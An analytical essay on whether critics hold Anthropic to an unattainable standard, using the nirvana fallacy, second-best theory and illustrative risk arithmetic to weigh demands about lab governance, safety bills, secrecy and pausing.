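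The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of resisting California's SB 1047, New York's RAISE Act and another bill called the AEGIS Act. One forum commenter defended the company's SB 1047 amendments as an attempt to replace a strong bill that could not pass with a weaker one that could. The governor vetoed even the weaker bill, so critics who imagine the original becoming law may be relying on a fabricated option. But Anthropic could have formally endorsed the bill, since Elon Musk, who ran xAI, publicly backed it. New York did enact a version of the RAISE Act, which Anthropic's policy chief, Jack Clark, had criticised. Anthropic wrote its 2026 draft bill itself, so nobody else forced the bill's weakest clauses on it.

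The charge about power most often involves the first error Demsetz described. If Anthropic had less power over AI, OpenAI and Google would probably have more, and critics need to show that this would be better. They could avoid the error by asking for limits on every lab, but the statement names only Anthropic.

Defenders of Anthropic can make the same mistakes. According to CA23, the company's real strategy is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research before going further. CA23 calls this one of the few fully worked-out plans, but predicts that the lead would be less than a month by then. If so, the long, careful pause meant to justify the race is a fabricated option.

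### What critics would count as adequate

The signatories do not describe the lab they would accept. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had done so in a document he wrote in 2017, which MIRI published in 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. He thought a project should have:

1. **Trustworthy command.** The people with legal and practical control of the project, including any AGI it runs, deserve that trust.
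2. **Research closure.** The project can keep discoveries within a trusted group, and does so by default.
3. **Strong operational security.** Foreign intelligence agencies cannot steal the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
4. **Commitment to the common good.** Its leaders and staff are credibly committed to the welfare of people now and in the long run.
5. **Alignment mindset.** Everyone expects alignment to be extremely hard and dangerous, and someone able to invent deep new safeguards has technical control.
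6. **Requisite resources.** The project has enough computing power, talent and unpublished ideas to lead less cautious projects by at least a year.

Yudkowsky graded each dimension in steps from "token" upwards and set apart the levels he considered unrealistic. These included military-grade security, because a state able to provide it might not itself be trustworthy. His list is not a plain case of the nirvana fallacy, because he tried to separate adequate levels from unattainable ones.

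Mikhail Samin, who signed the statement, made more specific complaints in *Unless its governance changes, Anthropic is untrustworthy* (2025). He argued that the company's board and trust are weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and that at least one director the trust appointed had shown no concern about catastrophic risk. He also accused Anthropic of having no practical account of how it would decide to stop scaling its models, and of using secret clauses to keep former employees from criticising it. One reader agreed that somebody should collect such evidence, but thought Samin was trying to lower trust in Anthropic more than to understand it, and that he had not allowed enough for leaders who honestly change their minds.

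The table separates demands that some organisation has met from those that none has met. The critics' complaints imply some of these demands.

| Demand | Source | Has anyone met it? |
|---|---|---|
| No secret gag clauses for former staff | Samin | Yes. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed down in 2024 |
| Endorse a strong safety bill | Center for AI Safety | Yes. Musk backed SB 1047 |
| Control by people with no financial stake | Samin | Partly. Anthropic's trust elects most directors, but insiders can overrule it |
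| State in advance when it would stop | Samin | Partly. Anthropic came closest, until February 2026 |
| Keep dangerous research closed | Yudkowsky | Partly. Leading labs withhold many methods, but staff move between them |
| Resist theft by the most capable states | Yudkowsky | No |
| A year's lead over less careful projects | Yudkowsky | Not now. GPT-4 led for 352 days |

Three of Yudkowsky's dimensions are missing because outsiders cannot observe whether a lab's leaders deserve trust, whether the whole company is committed to the common good, or whether the whole company expects alignment to be extremely hard.

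A defender cannot call the first two demands utopian, because a competitor or Anthropic itself has met them. A demand that nobody has met may still be possible. Next month, any lab could give an independent body the power to stop its training if its owners agreed, although none has. Defence against the most capable states would need techniques that do not yet exist. A one-year lead also depends on the other labs, and a lab could get one only by racing harder or persuading them to slow down.

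### Why use an ideal standard at all

Demsetz was writing about choices between institutions, but someone who asks how dangerous a lab is isn't making such a choice. If one airline's planes crash on one flight in a hundred and its rival's on one in fifty, passengers who must fly should pick the first airline, even though it isn't safe.

Regulators also have reason to set a fixed bar because, if they judged labs against each other, all the labs could loosen their safeguards together and still pass. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a goal that a nuclear accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already face. Americans' yearly risk of dying in an accident was about 5 in 10,000, so the limit was about 5 in 10 million. The goal also answers Zhang's objection, because the commission allowed some risk and measured it against the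 dangers people already accept. Even a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of AI killing everyone would be about 2,000 times that limit.

A lab that claims a special role invites a stricter standard than other labs. Courts similarly judge a doctor's treatment by the standards of competent doctors, not by what a passer-by could have done. Soares, writing as So8res (2026), makes the moral version of this argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. He admits he does not know whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone in order to do it more safely than the competition. But he argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

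Soares gives an example that doesn't depend on rivals' cooperation. When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a September interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans, Amodei instead discussed whether Coxon's warning was mainly about Anthropic. He came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Yet Evan Hubinger, a safety lead at Anthropic, wrote that month, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*. Amodei may think the risk is lower than Hubinger does, but if an employee can write that, the chief executive could have given his own estimate.

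If critics apply a stricter standard to companies that claim to be responsible, other companies may learn not to make that claim. One forum writer considered Anthropic the best frontier lab on safety and would have asked more of every other lab, but addressed a long list of safety requests only to Anthropic because it was the most likely to listen. This is a sensible use of a critic's time, but a newspaper reader who sees only the list could easily conclude that Anthropic is the worst lab on safety.

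The choice of standard also depends on how hard the problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks very good to someone who believes competence and real concern about safety will be enough. If the problem is far harder, he thinks the prospects are grim whichever company leads. People with different views of the difficulty could agree on every fact in Anthropic's record and still disagree about whether it is adequate.

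### When a step towards the ideal makes things worse

Knowing what an ideal lab would do does not establish that Anthropic should move in that direction. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed why in "The General Theory of Second Best" (1956). If an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting the others is in general no longer the best policy.

For example, suppose a country charges a tariff of 20 on all imports of a product, which costs 100 from the cheapest foreign producer and 110 from a neighbouring country. Buyers choose the cheapest producer and pay 120, but 20 of that goes to their own government, so the country as a whole spends 100. If the country then abolishes the tariff only for its neighbour, buyers switch to the neighbour and pay 110, and the government collects nothing. The country has moved closer to free trade, but it now spends 110 on the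 product instead of 100.

Two of the things critics ask of a lab can interact in the same way. Let x be how well a lab keeps its research secret and y how well outsiders can inspect its safety, each from 0 to 1. Suppose their combined value to the world is

W = 10xy − 4x − 3y

The figures are invented. Secrecy keeps dangerous methods from careless developers, but it also hides the lab's own carelessness. Inspection catches mistakes, but if the lab leaks information, it also spreads what the inspectors learn.

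| | No inspection | Full inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No secrecy | 0 | −3 |
| Full secrecy | −4 | +3 |

Each additional unit of secrecy changes the value by 10y − 4, where y is the level of inspection, so secrecy helps only when inspection is above 0.4. The ideal lab has both, but a lab with neither secrecy nor inspection would make things worse by adopting just one. Yudkowsky's list carries a similar risk, because a lab that acquires the resources for a long lead before it has trustworthy command and strong security becomes a more powerful version of what he feared.

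Anthropic's argument that a lone pause could make the world less safe has this form too. Lipsey and Lancaster's result shows only that this is possible. It also gives no general reason to prefer the present arrangement, so each proposed step needs its own evidence. For some steps, such as answering a question about extinction plainly or giving outside inspectors more access, it is hard to think of a plausible way the lab could make the world more dangerous by going first.

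### A wiser world and the company in this one

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith accepts much of the critics' ideal. He thinks no company, including his new employer, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to build it now. But he disagrees with the critics who conclude from this that Anthropic should close, because closing it would not make the world wiser.

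This reasoning avoids the nirvana fallacy, since Carlsmith compares the world with Anthropic to the world that would realistically exist without it. The main objection is that he treats the world's lack of wisdom as fixed, when Anthropic helps determine it. Governments may find it harder to ban a technology while respected, worried people are building it and arguing that it can be built carefully. Those people might also campaign for a ban if they were not working in the industry.

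The objection depends on how much Anthropic's closure would raise the chance of a ban. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% under a ban, 20% in a race that includes Anthropic and 24% in a race without it. If Anthropic stays and there is a 10% chance of a ban, the risk is 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5%. If it closes and the chance of a ban becomes b, the risk is 5b + 24(1 − b), which is lower than 18.5% only when b is above about 29%. On these invented figures, closure would have to nearly triple the chance of a ban. That seems unlikely in 2026, when Anthropic is one company among many. It would have been less far-fetched in 2021, when fewer companies had a stake in the race.

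A second difficulty concerns Anthropic's future conduct. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) imagined Professor Procrastinate, who is the best person to review a book but would never finish the review if he agreed to write it. They argued that he should decline, even though the best thing he could do is accept and write it. Similarly, it may be best for a careful lab to join the race and stop when the danger becomes too great, but that does not justify joining if the lab would not stop. A defender who assumes Anthropic would stop despite pressure from investors and rivals risks the third of Demsetz's errors, imagining better people than there are. Carlsmith doubts that it would stop, so his case has to rest on the good the company does before the danger becomes too great.

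Anthropic can also keep operating and argue for what a wiser world would do. It could tell Congress that no company, including Anthropic, should build superintelligence yet, and ask for a law that stops them all. Amodei has instead asked for a wait of two to three months between models. Most of his competitors have requested less than that, but Carlsmith's view of the danger would justify asking for much more.
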